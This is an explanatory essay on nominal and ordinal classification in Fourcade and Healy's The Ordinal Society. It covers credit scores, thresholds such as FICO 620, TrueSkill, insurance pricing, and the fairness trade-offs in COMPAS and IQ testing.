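# Nominal and ordinal classification in Fourcade and Healy's The Ordinal Society

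## What nominal and ordinal classification mean

Nominal classification sorts people and things into kinds according to what others consider them to be, such as citizen or foreigner, Catholic or Lutheran, Merlot or Pinot Noir. Ordinal classification places them higher or lower on a common scale, as schools do with marks and banks do with credit scores. The sociologists Marion Fourcade (University of California, Berkeley) and Kieran Healy (Duke University) rely heavily on this distinction in the theory of digital society they set out in *The Ordinal Society* (2024). They argue that companies and governments now record and score so much of what people do that measurement has become the normal way to run markets, public services and much of private life. They call the result a society "oriented toward, justified by, and governed through measurement".

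Fourcade and Healy deny that scores have replaced categories. In the *Symposium on The Ordinal Society* (2025), which consists of three reviews and a reply, they write that people now make nominal judgments "by way of ordinal technologies". A border agency, for example, still sorts travellers into the harmless and the suspect, but it uses a score to do so.

Nathan Genicot, who reviewed the book in French in *Classer, évaluer, hiérarchiser* (2024), remarks that Fourcade and Healy explain their central concept only from page 105, and refers readers to Fourcade's earlier articles. The most relevant is Fourcade's single-authored "Ordinalization" (*Sociological Theory*, 2016), which distinguishes three types of judgment, though the book's argument mostly needs two.

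### Essence, quantity and position

The three kinds of classification are nominal, cardinal and ordinal. Fourcade restated them with the sociologist Alex Barnard in a German article, *Das Unbehagen an der Ordinalisierung* (Barnard and Fourcade 2021), which gives the fuller set of examples.

A nominal judgment concerns essence. The classifier sorts objects, persons or ideas into kinds that do not overlap, as Linnaeus did with plants and animals in 1735. The classifier also downplays differences within a kind and emphasizes differences between kinds. In this way, people turned small gradations of physical appearance into sharply divided "races". In theory, no kind ranks above another.

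A cardinal judgment concerns quantity. To count things, people must first treat them as interchangeable. An election is the clearest example, since each vote adds one to the total however strongly the voter feels. Barnard and Fourcade use the French census of 1800 to illustrate how much counting and describing can differ. The central government asked each département for population figures, but the officials in Paris received detailed monographs on local life, which they could neither add up nor compare.

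An ordinal judgment ranks things relative to one another, as better or worse, or higher or lower. Like a nominal judgment, it requires somebody to assess a thing's qualities and not just its amount. It also needs a common standard, as a cardinal judgment does, but a cardinal judgment counts things and so ranks them as more or less.

A bottle of wine from Saint-Émilion, near Bordeaux, can be judged in all three ways. Calling it a Saint-Émilion is a nominal judgment, based on where the grapes grew, and no winemaker's skill can turn a Napa Merlot into one. When the owner of the estate counts 40,000 bottles in the vintage, that is a cardinal judgment, in which every bottle counts the same. When a critic gives the wine 95 points out of 100, that is an ordinal judgment, which places it above a Napa Merlot with 93 and below a Barolo with 97. To rank them, the critic has to treat three wines that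 their makers might call incomparable as having more or less of one thing, quality. Barnard and Fourcade describe this kind of resistance in Burgundy, where a grower in Vosne-Romanée will insist that no one can compare the local red with that of Morey-St-Denis, a few kilometres away, though growers in both places use only Pinot Noir.

People often use cardinal judgments to make ordinal ones. For example, the number of bottles each Saint-Émilion estate produces can be used to rank the estates. This is one reason the book can use the simpler contrast between kinds and positions.

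### Stevens and Blau

The terms "nominal" and "ordinal", as names for types of scale, come from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how far one can change the numerals without invalidating the scale.

On a nominal scale the numerals are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts, and any two players can swap theirs. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so one may replace every value *x* by *f*(*x*), for any function *f* that always increases. Stevens's standard example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, also has equal steps, so the only permitted changes have the form *ax* + *b* (with *a* positive), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero,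 so the only permitted changes have the form *ax*, as in converting feet to inches. Because Stevens counts plain counting, of eggs or pennies, as a ratio scale, Fourcade's cardinal type corresponds to his ratio scale, the highest of the four. Her scheme has no counterpart to the interval scale.

The rules have practical consequences. Suppose that two critics give one wine 80 and 98 points, and both give another wine 88. The first wine has the higher average, 89 against 88. If the points express only an order, however, one may relabel 98 as 90, because 80, 88 and 90 keep the same order. The first wine's average then drops to 85, below the second wine's, though neither critic has changed their judgment. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely average ordinal scores and often learn something from it, but he advised caution about the conclusions. Some statisticians think the scheme is a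 poor guide to data analysis. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were reviving it without addressing the old criticisms. Fourcade's argument depends little on that dispute, because she studies what people do when they judge, while Stevens asked what arithmetic a set of numerals allows.

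Ordinal judgment in Fourcade's sense doesn't require numbers. Barnard and Fourcade report that French experts long assessed a person's intelligence by ability, virtue and talent, even as Americans were turning to IQ tests. Unlike a ranking of minerals by hardness, from talc to diamond, ordinal judgment also usually has a good end and a bad end, so people think worse of a borrower with a low score.

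Peter Blau, a Vienna-born American sociologist, came closer to Fourcade's subject. In a 1974 address and a series of later books, he tried to explain social life by the make-up of whole populations, as Scott and Calhoun (2004) recount in *Peter Michael Blau*. The encyclopedia entry *Social Inequality* summarises the two dimensions he used. Nominal parameters, which would include religion, give a population its heterogeneity, and graduated parameters, which would include income, give it its inequality.

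Blau could draw conclusions from nominal groups without ranking them. In a town with 100 Jews and 900 Christians, 50 marriages between the groups would mean that half the Jews had married out, but fewer than 6 per cent of the Christians. The whole difference comes from the size of the groups. Fourcade's nominal and ordinal types closely match Blau's pair, but she starts earlier than he does, with the institutions that define the categories and scales, whereas his theory takes a population's religions and incomes as given.

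### A credit score

The FICO score, devised by the American company of the same name, is the kind of example the book uses. It turns a person's credit record, mainly past payments and current debts, into a whole number from 300 to 850, and lenders take a higher number to mean a lower risk of default.

A credit score has the form of a quantity but is used as a position in an order, as Stevens's test shows. If a lender accepts everyone with a score of 700 or more, squaring every applicant's score and moving the cutoff to 490,000 would leave it accepting exactly the same people. Similarly, if a lender uses a table to set lower interest rates for higher scores, relabeling the rows changes nobody's rate as long as the rows stay in the same order. The score also has no true zero, so a person with 800 is not twice as creditworthy as a person with 400. And a gap of 40 points near the bottom of the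 range does not represent the same change in the chance of default as a gap of 40 points near the top.

Intelligence tests raised the same problem a century ago. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern test with Théodore Simon, held that it could rank intellects but not measure them as one measures a surface. Stevens thought much the same of later tests, and described them as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

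The FICO scale rises in small steps and has no natural break between good borrowers and bad. Lenders divide borrowers into groups by setting thresholds. Writers on scoring, including Fourcade and Healy, often loosely call such scales continuous, but a continuous quantity can take any value between two others, and there is no FICO score between 699 and 700. The scale has 551 possible values for well over a hundred million scored Americans, so on average more than 180,000 people share each one.

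A critic's 95 points and a credit score of 780 are both ordinal in this sense, but they have different bases. Genicot objects that the book tends to put a customer's rating of a hotel or a taxi driver on the same level as a bank's score for a borrower. The customer expresses a preference, and many such ratings together make a reputation. The bank's score is meant to predict behaviour, and statistics on past borrowers can show whether it does. The objection is sound, and it shows that "ordinal" describes the form of a judgment but not its basis.

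### Kinds that have a rank

Caste looks like a counterexample to the idea that nominal classification sorts people into kinds without ranking them. A caste is a kind that people belong to by birth, but castes are ranked, with Brahmins at the top.

In *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966), a study of the Indian caste system, the French anthropologist Louis Dumont distinguished stratification from hierarchy, which sociologists tend to conflate. Stratification, in his usage, is a modern idea. It takes individuals who could in principle be treated as equals and arranges them in layers by how much they have of something, such as income or power. Hierarchy ranks the parts of a whole by their relation to that whole. Dumont argued that in India this ranking followed the religious opposition of pure and impure, which is why a priest could stand above a king who had far more wealth and command, even though the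 king would come first on a scale of power. Other scholars of India have accused Dumont of taking the Brahmins' view of caste for everybody's, but the conceptual distinction holds despite that criticism.

A hierarchy of kinds can be told apart from an ordinal classification by where a person's rank comes from. Caste is nominal classification with ranks attached to the kinds, so others know a person's standing once they know the caste, and no conduct or achievement moves the person up. In ordinal classification, the rank comes from assessing the person on a scale that applies to everyone, and it can change with the next assessment. The titles of Saint-Émilion mix the two in a milder form. The district grades its own estates and places *premier grand cru classé* above *grand cru classé*. An estate holds its title by assessment and can lose it at the next revision, even though the title looks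 like the name of a kind.

Greta Krippner, citing the book, notes in the symposium that a nominal classification specifies "what kind" rather than "more" or "less", but may still indicate priority or hierarchy. American segregation was a classification of this kind. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. The Court reasoned that separation implied no inferiority, and that any Black passenger who saw a badge of inferiority in it had put it there. The doctrine of "separate but equal" thus presented a hierarchy as a mere difference of kind. The Court abandoned it for public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), when it found separate schools inherently unequal.

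The three types are ideal types, Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified concepts against which one compares a messier reality, so cases like these don't refute the scheme. Barnard and Fourcade write that all three are found everywhere, tangled together or turning into one another. An election needs a nominal decision about who counts as a citizen, a cardinal count of the votes and an ordinal ranking of the candidates. *Categories All the Way Down* (Fourcade and Healy 2017) goes further and describes a cycle in which measures produce kinds, and the kinds, once people take them for natural, become the basis of new measures. The useful question about any given practice is which type of judgment determines the outcome.

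### Position in a market

A person's classification situation is the position that a scoring or sorting system gives them in a market, and the effects of that position on their life chances. The term adapts Weber's "class situation". A borrower whom lenders classify as a poor risk is in a different classification situation from a neighbour with the same wage and a better credit record.

Eigencapital is the advantage a person gains from how they appear in the data that institutions hold and use. The concept is modelled on cultural capital, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the manners, tastes and diplomas that make life easier for some people. The prefix comes from the eigenvector, which in linear algebra can summarise a large table of relations by giving each member a position.

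Nitsan Chorev takes eigencapital to be a single ranking that does not exist yet but is on its way, and she doubts that anyone has a reason to build it. She asks why a credit card company and a university administrator would want to rely on the same metric when each could design one for its own needs. She finds little evidence of a move towards a single ranking outside China's social credit system, and suspects that China is the exception because its government is centralised. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted that everyone would have a place on one explicit scale. They point out that China has several social credit systems and the United States has many competing credit scores. A single credit score represents eigencapital as poorly as a single diploma represents cultural capital.

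They are right about what the text literally says. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's review essay *Every Relevant Detail* quotes the book's statement that the data about a person are "not all gathered into a single place or condensed down to a single quantity". But Chorev's reading has some basis in the book, which ties eigencapital to the "totality" of a person's dealings with the digital economy. Krippner also quotes a playful line from the book about "one score that will bind them all".

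The Ordinal Society describes a person's standing as a vector, or list of numbers, and two such lists cannot always be ranked against each other. If one person has a high credit score but poor ratings as a ride-hailing passenger, and another has the reverse, neither ranks above the other until someone decides how much each number counts. A mortgage lender and a ride-hailing company have good reason to weight the numbers differently.

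## How scoring spread and how it creates new categories

Fourcade and Healy trace the rise of scoring first to a change in what people accept as fair, and then to computers. Governments and firms long used nominal classification openly to decide who could vote, own land or borrow. During the twentieth century, liberal democracies came to distrust this practice because a country that considers its citizens equal has trouble defending a rule that sorts them by race or sex. In "Ordinalization", Fourcade argued that ranking suits such a country better because a common scale has a place for everyone, and a person's place on it can seem to result from their own conduct. She uses the term "ordinalization" for the spread of ranking and scoring as the accepted way to make decisions about people.

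### Credit after 1974

American consumer credit followed this sequence closely. In the early 1970s a bank could still demand a husband's signature before lending to a married woman, or disregard her wages because she might have children. Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, and two years later added race, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. These became protected categories, traits that the law bars from use in certain decisions. According to The Nation's *How Companies Turn Your Facebook Activity Into a Credit Score*, lawsuits under the Act have often concerned human bias, such as a lender offering a Black woman an unfair rate.

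Scoring reduced that danger for lenders. Fair, Isaac, the company behind FICO, had sold its first scoring system in 1958, but the Act gave lenders a legal reason to want one. They could easily defend a formula that left out sex and race. The amended Act also let them consider age, which it otherwise largely ruled out, if their scoring system was "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound". Scoring has since become the dominant way lenders make decisions in the United States, as Kiviat noted in *Credit Scoring in the United States* (2019).

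In *Classification Situations* (2017, reprinted from a 2013 article), Fourcade and Healy describe the American credit market as both a levelling force and a source of new social differences. Lenders accepted people they would once have rejected because of the group they belonged to, then charged them different rates according to their scores. Fourcade and Healy add that scoring also spread to insurance, real estate and employment, so advantages and disadvantages could accumulate. For example, a missed card payment could now count against someone looking for a flat.

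Despite the promise to judge only conduct, credit scores have always depended partly on other things. One factor is the share of their credit limit that people use. If someone owes $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit and the bank cuts the limit to $4,000, that share rises from 20 to 50 per cent and the score falls, though the customer has done nothing. Banks cut the limits of large numbers of customers during the 2008 financial crisis.

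### What digital services added

A credit file of the 1970s held little more than loans and repayments, but web companies could record almost everything their users did in real time. In their reply to the symposium, Fourcade and Healy argue that the turning point came when advertising became the web's main source of revenue. Companies then had a reason to give services away in exchange for data, and with smartphones this exchange went on for most of the day. Fourcade and Healy do not think any of this was inevitable.

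Companies also redesigned social life so they could measure it. According to *Every Relevant Detail*, Facebook introduced its Like button in 2009 to replace written comments with something it could count. Twenty people who might each have typed "congratulations" under an engagement photo now pressed a button, which gave the company twenty identical data points.

Ranking is as old as bureaucracy, and insurers and lenders developed some of its main techniques long before digital computers. Early in the twentieth century, the insurer New York Life started each applicant at 100, which represented average mortality, and added or subtracted points for factors such as build and family history. Credit bureaus already kept files on people's habits and reputations in the nineteenth century.

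*Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2022 article in which the sociologists Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman compared insurance pricing with credit scoring. In the exchange, Fourcade and Healy concede that insurers and lenders have always assessed behaviour, but usually in combination with race, sex, marital status or religion. In their view, the law now pushes such traits out of the calculation, and companies can now collect data quickly and on a huge scale.

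Critics have questioned this claim about degree. In her review, Viljoen says Fourcade and Healy must show both that ranking is central to a computerised society and that this differs from how earlier societies produced order. She thinks they argue neither point directly, but finds the book largely persuasive. Krippner points to the historian Daniel Rodgers, whose *Age of Fracture* (2011) describes American ideas and institutions breaking into smaller pieces from the Reagan years onwards and hardly mentions computers. Rodgers's history is less of a problem for Fourcade and Healy than it may seem, since they also say the distrust of categories came before the technology.

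### From a scale back to kinds

Institutions usually set thresholds on their scoring scales and then name the groups that result. If they had used the scores without dividing them into groups, scoring would have made categories less important.

Intelligence tests are an early case. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. Many American schools call a child gifted at 130, two standard deviations above the average, which about one child in 44 reaches. The distribution of scores has no break at 130, and a child who scores 129 one week could well score 131 the next, because a typical test has a standard error of about three points. But the school puts a child who scores 131 in a special class and leaves one who scores 129 where she was, and teachers and parents come to speak of giftedness as something a child either has or lacks.

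The bond market has a similar line. The rating agencies S&P and Fitch grade bonds from AAA downwards. BBB– is the lowest "investment grade", and BB+, one notch below, is the highest "speculative", or junk, grade. The difference in default risk between the two is modest. But in 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds, and many pension funds and insurers have their own limits, so a company downgraded from BBB– to BB+ can lose many of its buyers at once.

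In American mortgage lending, the best-known line was a FICO score of 620. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers below it, and 620 became a common boundary for "subprime". The line changed how lenders behaved. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig studied loans to borrowers who had documented little of their income. Lenders could sell these loans to investors more easily when the borrower scored just above 620. Among the loans lenders sold, those just above the line defaulted some 10 to 25 per cent more often than those just below it, despite the borrowers' slightly better scores. The likely reason is that lenders checked applicants less carefully when they expected to pass the risk on.

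The scales also rest on earlier classifications, hence the title *Categories All the Way Down*. Fourcade and Healy's example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. It combines students' test scores and grades with spending per student and a survey in which deans, lawyers and judges rate the schools' reputations. Somebody had to decide what counts as a test score or as spending, and the survey measures the same pecking order that the ranking then reports. Deans try to improve each measure in turn and sometimes find that two conflict, as when a school can't raise both its diversity and its test scores from the applicants it has.

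### TrueSkill

Fourcade and Healy's clearest example of a system that both ranks and sorts is TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games on Xbox. According to Microsoft Research, its purpose is to identify and track players' skills and use these to put them into competitive matches. Games from *Halo 3* to *Forza Motorsport 7* have used it.

TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player, an estimate of skill (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). A newcomer starts with μ = 25 and σ of about 8.3. After a match, μ rises for players who did better than expected and falls for those who did worse. It moves further when the result is surprising or σ is large. σ shrinks as a player completes more matches. The original version uses only the final standings, so a narrow win counts as much as a lopsided one.

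Microsoft's researchers ranked players on leaderboards by μ − 3σ, a level that a player's true skill almost certainly exceeds. A player with μ = 30 and σ = 2 gets 24 points, while a player with μ = 32 and σ = 4 gets 20 and ranks lower, despite having the higher estimated skill. So even in a game, the ranking depends on how the designers choose to treat uncertainty.

The system uses the same estimates to pair players of similar strength, so that most matches are neither hopeless nor dull. *Halo Infinite*, which uses the successor TrueSkill 2, also shows its players named tiers from Bronze to Onyx. Such categories "fall out" of the ranking, in the book's phrase, which Viljoen quotes.

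Fourcade and Healy think companies are carrying this method from closed worlds, where designers define winning, into the open world of jobs, loans and dating. Scores are harder to check there. When TrueSkill rates a player as weak, the player's next match tests that rating, but a lender that turns down an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Whether a score classifies anyone

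The sociologist Rogers Brubaker objects to treating scoring as a form of classification. He sees it as an alternative, because classification requires classes and a score places people on a gradient without creating any. In his account, what people receive once depended on who they were, as judged by stable and familiar categories, and now depends increasingly on what they do, as recorded by machines. He adds that firms often used categories only because they lacked measurements. An insurer that can't find out how far people drive may use their sex as a rough substitute, but it needs the substitute less once it can read the mileage.

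Brubaker knows that lenders use thresholds, but he thinks the resulting groups are too fleeting to matter much. He calls them "nonce-classifications", made for a single use. FICO sells the formula, the credit bureaus supply the data, and each lender draws its own line for each kind of loan. FICO sorts scores into five bands from "poor" to "exceptional" to help consumers read them, but the bands have no general bearing on who gets credit. Fannie Mae, the other government-backed buyer of mortgages, illustrates his point. Its 2025 rules for loans that a human underwriter assesses contained six minimum scores between 620 and 720, which depended on such things as whether the borrower was buying or refinancing, how many homes the building contained and how large the borrower's other debts were. People with a score of 650 who fell short of one of these minimums had little else in common, and most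 of them would never have known they were in a group.

Krippner and Hirschman reply that a "subprime borrower" is not a nonce-classification. They accept much of Brubaker's case and withdraw their own earlier suggestion that scoring gives each person a unique score. They now say that the path by which a person arrives at the score is unique. An insurer's table uses categories such as age and sex that exist without it, while a credit score can create a new category. People also share the experience of being refused credit. Krippner and Hirschman still expect such groups to be weaker than the older kind, and expect this to affect how people organise against them.

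Part of this dispute is over the word "classification," which Fourcade and Healy use for any way of telling people apart, including ranking, and Brubaker reserves for sets of categories. The rest is about whether the groups last, and the history of the 620 line suggests that some do. A threshold that one lender picks for one product has little lasting effect, but one that many institutions share and someone names can create a lasting category of person, as it did when mortgage buyers made 620 matter to lenders across the country. The name can also outlast the threshold. American bank regulators put the boundary of subprime at 660 in 2001, and people went on using the word without agreeing on the number.

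In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans that lenders submit to its automated underwriting software, which makes its own assessment of the borrower's credit record and finances. At the start of 2026, therefore, Fannie Mae's fixed minimums mattered mainly for loans that people still underwrite by hand. This partly fits Brubaker's picture, in which a finer assessment replaces a crude cutoff. But the software still gives the lender one of a few results, such as "Approve" or "Refer with Caution", because the lender must eventually either make the loan or refuse it.

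### The case of insurance

Credit supports Fourcade and Healy's argument best, and insurance supports it much less. Krippner reports that American insurers still set prices largely by age, sex and marital status, although they advertise personal prices. The best-known alternative is telematics, in which a device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records braking, cornering and speed. Krippner and Hirschman cite a series of studies that found telematics had changed little. One of these, François and Voldoire's study of car insurance in the 2010s, is titled *The Revolution That Did Not Happen* (2022).

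When insurers do use behavioural data, they tend to assign the driver to a class by the usual demographic variables first and then adjust the price a little. Suppose that the class price is $3,000 for an unmarried man of 19 and $1,200 for a married woman of 40, and that the tracker can move either price by up to 15 per cent. If he drives perfectly and she drives terribly, he pays $2,550 and she pays $1,380, so he still pays $1,170 more because of his class.

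Krippner and Hirschman explain this partly by the nature of insurance, which needs a group of people to share losses. If an insurer could charge each person exactly what they were going to cost, there would be nothing left to share. Custom matters as well, since insurers could price individual risk factors a century ago, as New York Life shows, but mostly continued to price by class.

Fourcade and Healy attribute more of the difference between lending and insurance to the law. Federal law governs lending and strictly limits the use of protected categories, whereas states regulate private insurance and many still let insurers use sex and age. Insurers have therefore had less reason to change. They add that the insurance industry is "catching up fast", citing a single article. They also argue that a table of group prices and a set of individual scores are two views of the same data, so that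 even group pricing is less of an exception than it looks.

Two cases from January 2025 lend some support to the first of these claims. The Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting customers' driving data without their proper consent and selling it to consumer reporting agencies whose reports insurers used to set premiums or refuse cover. The company agreed to stop giving such data to those agencies for five years. Texas sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that it had gathered driving data from the phones of more than 45 million Americans through software hidden in other companies' apps. Studies of how many drivers sign up for trackers would miss such data. But neither case shows how much of anyone's premium depended on it.

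Scores can also enter a premium without a tracker. In most states, car insurers use scores based on credit records, alongside age and marital status. Insurance therefore seems to have added scores while keeping its categories. This is compatible with Fourcade and Healy's view that scoring is pervasive but hasn't displaced everything else. They also say that institutions increasingly treat scoring as their "first and most legitimate choice", which is accurate for American lenders but not yet for American car insurers, who still start from the driver's class.

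### Outside the rich West

Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, asks in the symposium where the ordinal society exists. To reduce the effect of income differences, he compares middle-class people in Atlanta with middle-class people in Buenos Aires or Mexico City rather than with poor farmers. By his figures, about 61 per cent of Mexicans and 66 per cent of Brazilians use smartphones, and Facebook use per head is higher in both countries than in the United States. Credit scores matter there too, but Pardo-Guerra doubts that people organise their lives around such numbers as much as Americans do. He notes that neither country has a direct equivalent of Credit Karma, a company that helps people track and manage their scores. He suggests that employers and officials may have less use for automated judgment where clerical labour is cheap. Brazil is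 perhaps not his best example, since its credit bureau Serasa has a free app that shows people their scores and offers them loans.

Fourcade and Healy agree that countries differ, and say their two main cases, the United States and China, are already very unlike each other. They expect targeted advertising to be less pervasive in poorer countries, but think governments there may adopt scoring directly, without first building the older institutions. But digital government can identify people without ranking them. India's Aadhaar system, which Chorev mentions for a different purpose, uses fingerprints and iris scans to give residents an identity number. It has helped people without documents claim benefits.

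The book is centred on the West, as the geographer Julien Migozzi grants, but the best evidence that its argument applies elsewhere comes from his work in South Africa. He began fieldwork on housing and segregation there in 2015 and expected to study house prices. *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* (2025) recounts that everyone he met, from estate agents in the townships to bankers in boardrooms, kept bringing up credit scores. Under apartheid the state had assigned each person to a race and legally barred Black South Africans from owning homes in most of the country. After 1994 the new democracy promised them home ownership as part of citizenship, but by the time of his research a bad score could keep them from getting a mortgage. South Africa, like the United States, had outlawed sorting people by categories such as race, and its lenders had turned to ranking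 them by score. Migozzi found that the scores still sorted people and neighbourhoods along racial lines.

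## Whether scores that ignore group membership are fair and legitimate

The case for scores begins with a civil rights demand that institutions judge people by what they do, not by what kind of person they are. Feminists made this demand of car insurers as well as banks. In their exchange with Brubaker and colleagues, Fourcade and Healy recall that the National Organization for Women sued Pennsylvania's car insurers for overcharging people who drove little, many of them women. It lost, but the state's regulators later banned pricing by sex, and insurers came to give more weight to mileage.

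Canada made a similar change to its immigration rules. Until the 1960s it openly favoured white immigrants. In 1967 it began giving applicants points for factors such as education, age and language, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. Fourcade (2021), in *The unbearable rightness of being ranked*, notes that this was part of an official effort to end racial discrimination. An official would probably have turned away a Jamaican nurse in 1955, but under the new rules she could qualify through her training and her English.

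Fourcade and Healy see some truth both in the view that behavioural scoring can count as "a real political accomplishment" and in the suspicion that institutions choose and weight the data so that old advantages survive under a neutral appearance.

### How group differences return

Fourcade's term "phantom de-categorization" describes the apparent removal of group differences from a score when those differences still shape the data behind it. Two bus drivers might earn the same wage and have their cars break down in the same week. One borrows $900 from his parents for the repair. The other's parents have no savings, so he pays the garage himself and falls more than 30 days behind on his credit card. His bank reports the late payment to the credit bureau, and the formula lowers his score. When both men apply for a mortgage, the lender has an accurate record that one paid on time and the other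 didn't, but no record that only one could borrow from his parents.

Such differences in family help follow racial lines in the United States. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median white family had $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $45,000. If savings help people pay on time, average scores will differ by race even though the formula never uses race. *Every Relevant Detail* quotes the book as saying that group differences that the law "kicks out the door come back in through the window".

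The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported on a study that followed this process from childhood. Opportunity Insights, a research group based at Harvard, linked credit files to census and tax data for about 1 per cent of US residents. For people born between 1978 and 1985, the data also included what their parents earned and where they grew up. By age 25, those whose parents were in the lowest-earning fifth had an average credit score of 615.

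*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) complicates the story of the bus drivers. People's income, how much it varied, and their measured wealth explained only a small part of the differences in repayment between groups. Where people grew up had a large separate effect. Adults from places where poor children tend to move up economically repaid more reliably than other adults with the same income. A lack of $900 is therefore at most part of the explanation. But people don't choose where they grow up or how much their parents saved, so the result still supports Fourcade's argument that scores treat people's circumstances as if they were their conduct.

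### What happens when researchers add a credit score

In *Credit Scores and the Moralization of Inequality*, Healy (2015) presented work with Fourcade that used a large survey of American adults. Respondents reported their own credit scores, a crude measure that still predicted credit-related behaviour extremely well. Once the analysis included these scores, race, gender, occupation and education lost most or all of their power to predict people's financial situations. Closer analysis showed that social structure, especially the make-up of families, was still present but "largely invisible".

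A score can be correlated with race even if race adds no information about risk once the score is known. Suppose that 70 per cent of white borrowers and 40 per cent of Black borrowers have a high score. Suppose also that 10 per cent of people with a high score and 50 per cent of people with a low one get into financial trouble, whatever their race. Then 22 per cent of white borrowers and 34 per cent of Black borrowers get into trouble. Race adds nothing to the prediction here only because the score already reflects the whole difference in risk between the groups.

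The finding is also partly circular, since a score based on payments and debts is bound to predict other facts about payments and debts. The Opportunity Insights researchers had actual scores and later repayment records. They found that among people with the same score, Black borrowers and those from poor families fell behind more often than others, so by this test the scores were too generous to both groups. But among people who went on to repay equally well, the same two groups had received lower scores, which makes the scores look too harsh by this second test.

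### COMPAS and unequal errors

A dispute over criminal justice shows how two such tests can conflict. COMPAS is a score that American courts and parole boards have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In the mid-2010s it drew on a questionnaire with 137 items. None were about race, but many were about things other than the defendant's own conduct, such as whether a parent had been in prison or how much crime there was in the neighbourhood. Fourcade and Healy attribute this to a shortage of data. Credit bureaus have detailed records of how people repay, but nobody has comparable records of the behaviour that leads to arrest, so COMPAS relied on information about the groups and places a defendant came from. It therefore never fully met the demand to judge people by their conduct.

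*Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same for both groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues checked this in the *Washington Post* the same year and largely agreed. Among defendants who scored 7 out of 10, 61 per cent of Black defendants and 60 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

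An invented example shows how both sides could be right. A court rates 1,000 people in each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those rated high and 20 per cent of those rated low reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of all members who reoffend, which is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
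| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Rated low | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders rated high) | 300 of 500, or 60% | 100 of 700, or about 14% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders rated low) | 50 of 500, or 10% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

The base rate alone produces the difference. If *p* is the base rate and *h* the share of the group rated high, then 0.6*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) = *p*, which gives *h* = (*p* − 0.2)/0.4. False positives make up 40 per cent of those rated high, so the false positive rate is 0.4*h*/(1 − *p*), or (*p* − 0.2)/(1 − *p*). This rate rises with *p*, even though a high rating means the same in both groups.

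The court could equalise the false positive rates by moving people in group A from high to low. If it picked them at random, it would have to move about 571 of the 750 people rated high. But then about 48 per cent of the people rated low in group A would reoffend, against 20 per cent in group B. A judge would need to know the defendant's group to interpret the rating, and the court would have to treat people differently by group to produce it.

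*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that the conflict is general. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot both indicate the same risk in each group and make each kind of error at the same rate in each group. A judge has reason to care most that a 7 indicates the same risk for everyone, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to care most about the chance of getting a 7 anyway. The proofs show that a court has to choose between these criteria, but not which one it should prefer.

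Fourcade and Healy direct their criticism at the base rates. Courts cannot observe reoffending, so they rely on arrests and charges, which depend partly on where the police look. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2013 that Black Americans were 3.7 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, though the two groups used it at similar rates. If some of group A's 50 per cent reflects heavier policing, a score can pass Northpointe's test and still overstate the danger that members of group A pose. The score can also help cause the reoffending it predicts, since a person who is jailed because of it and loses a job and a home may become more likely to reoffend.

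COMPAS was not very accurate either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online. The participants' pooled guesses were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

### Why a rank feels deserved

IQ testing in the United States shows how a score can make an unequal outcome look legitimate. The army tested about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War. The psychologist Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to argue that northern Europeans were the most intelligent immigrants, a conclusion he withdrew in 1930. Schools used IQ tests to assign children to different classes. Because every child answered the same kind of questions, a low placement seemed to reflect the child's own ability.

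In *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), a federal court examined California's use of IQ tests to place children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Black children were about a tenth of the state's pupils but a quarter of those in these classes. The judge, Robert Peckham, barred the state from using the tests to place Black children in them. He noted that test designers had earlier removed or balanced questions on which one sex did better, but had made no such adjustment for race. The designers' choices were therefore part of the reason boys and girls had equal average scores, yet people treated the gap between Black and white children as something the tests had discovered.

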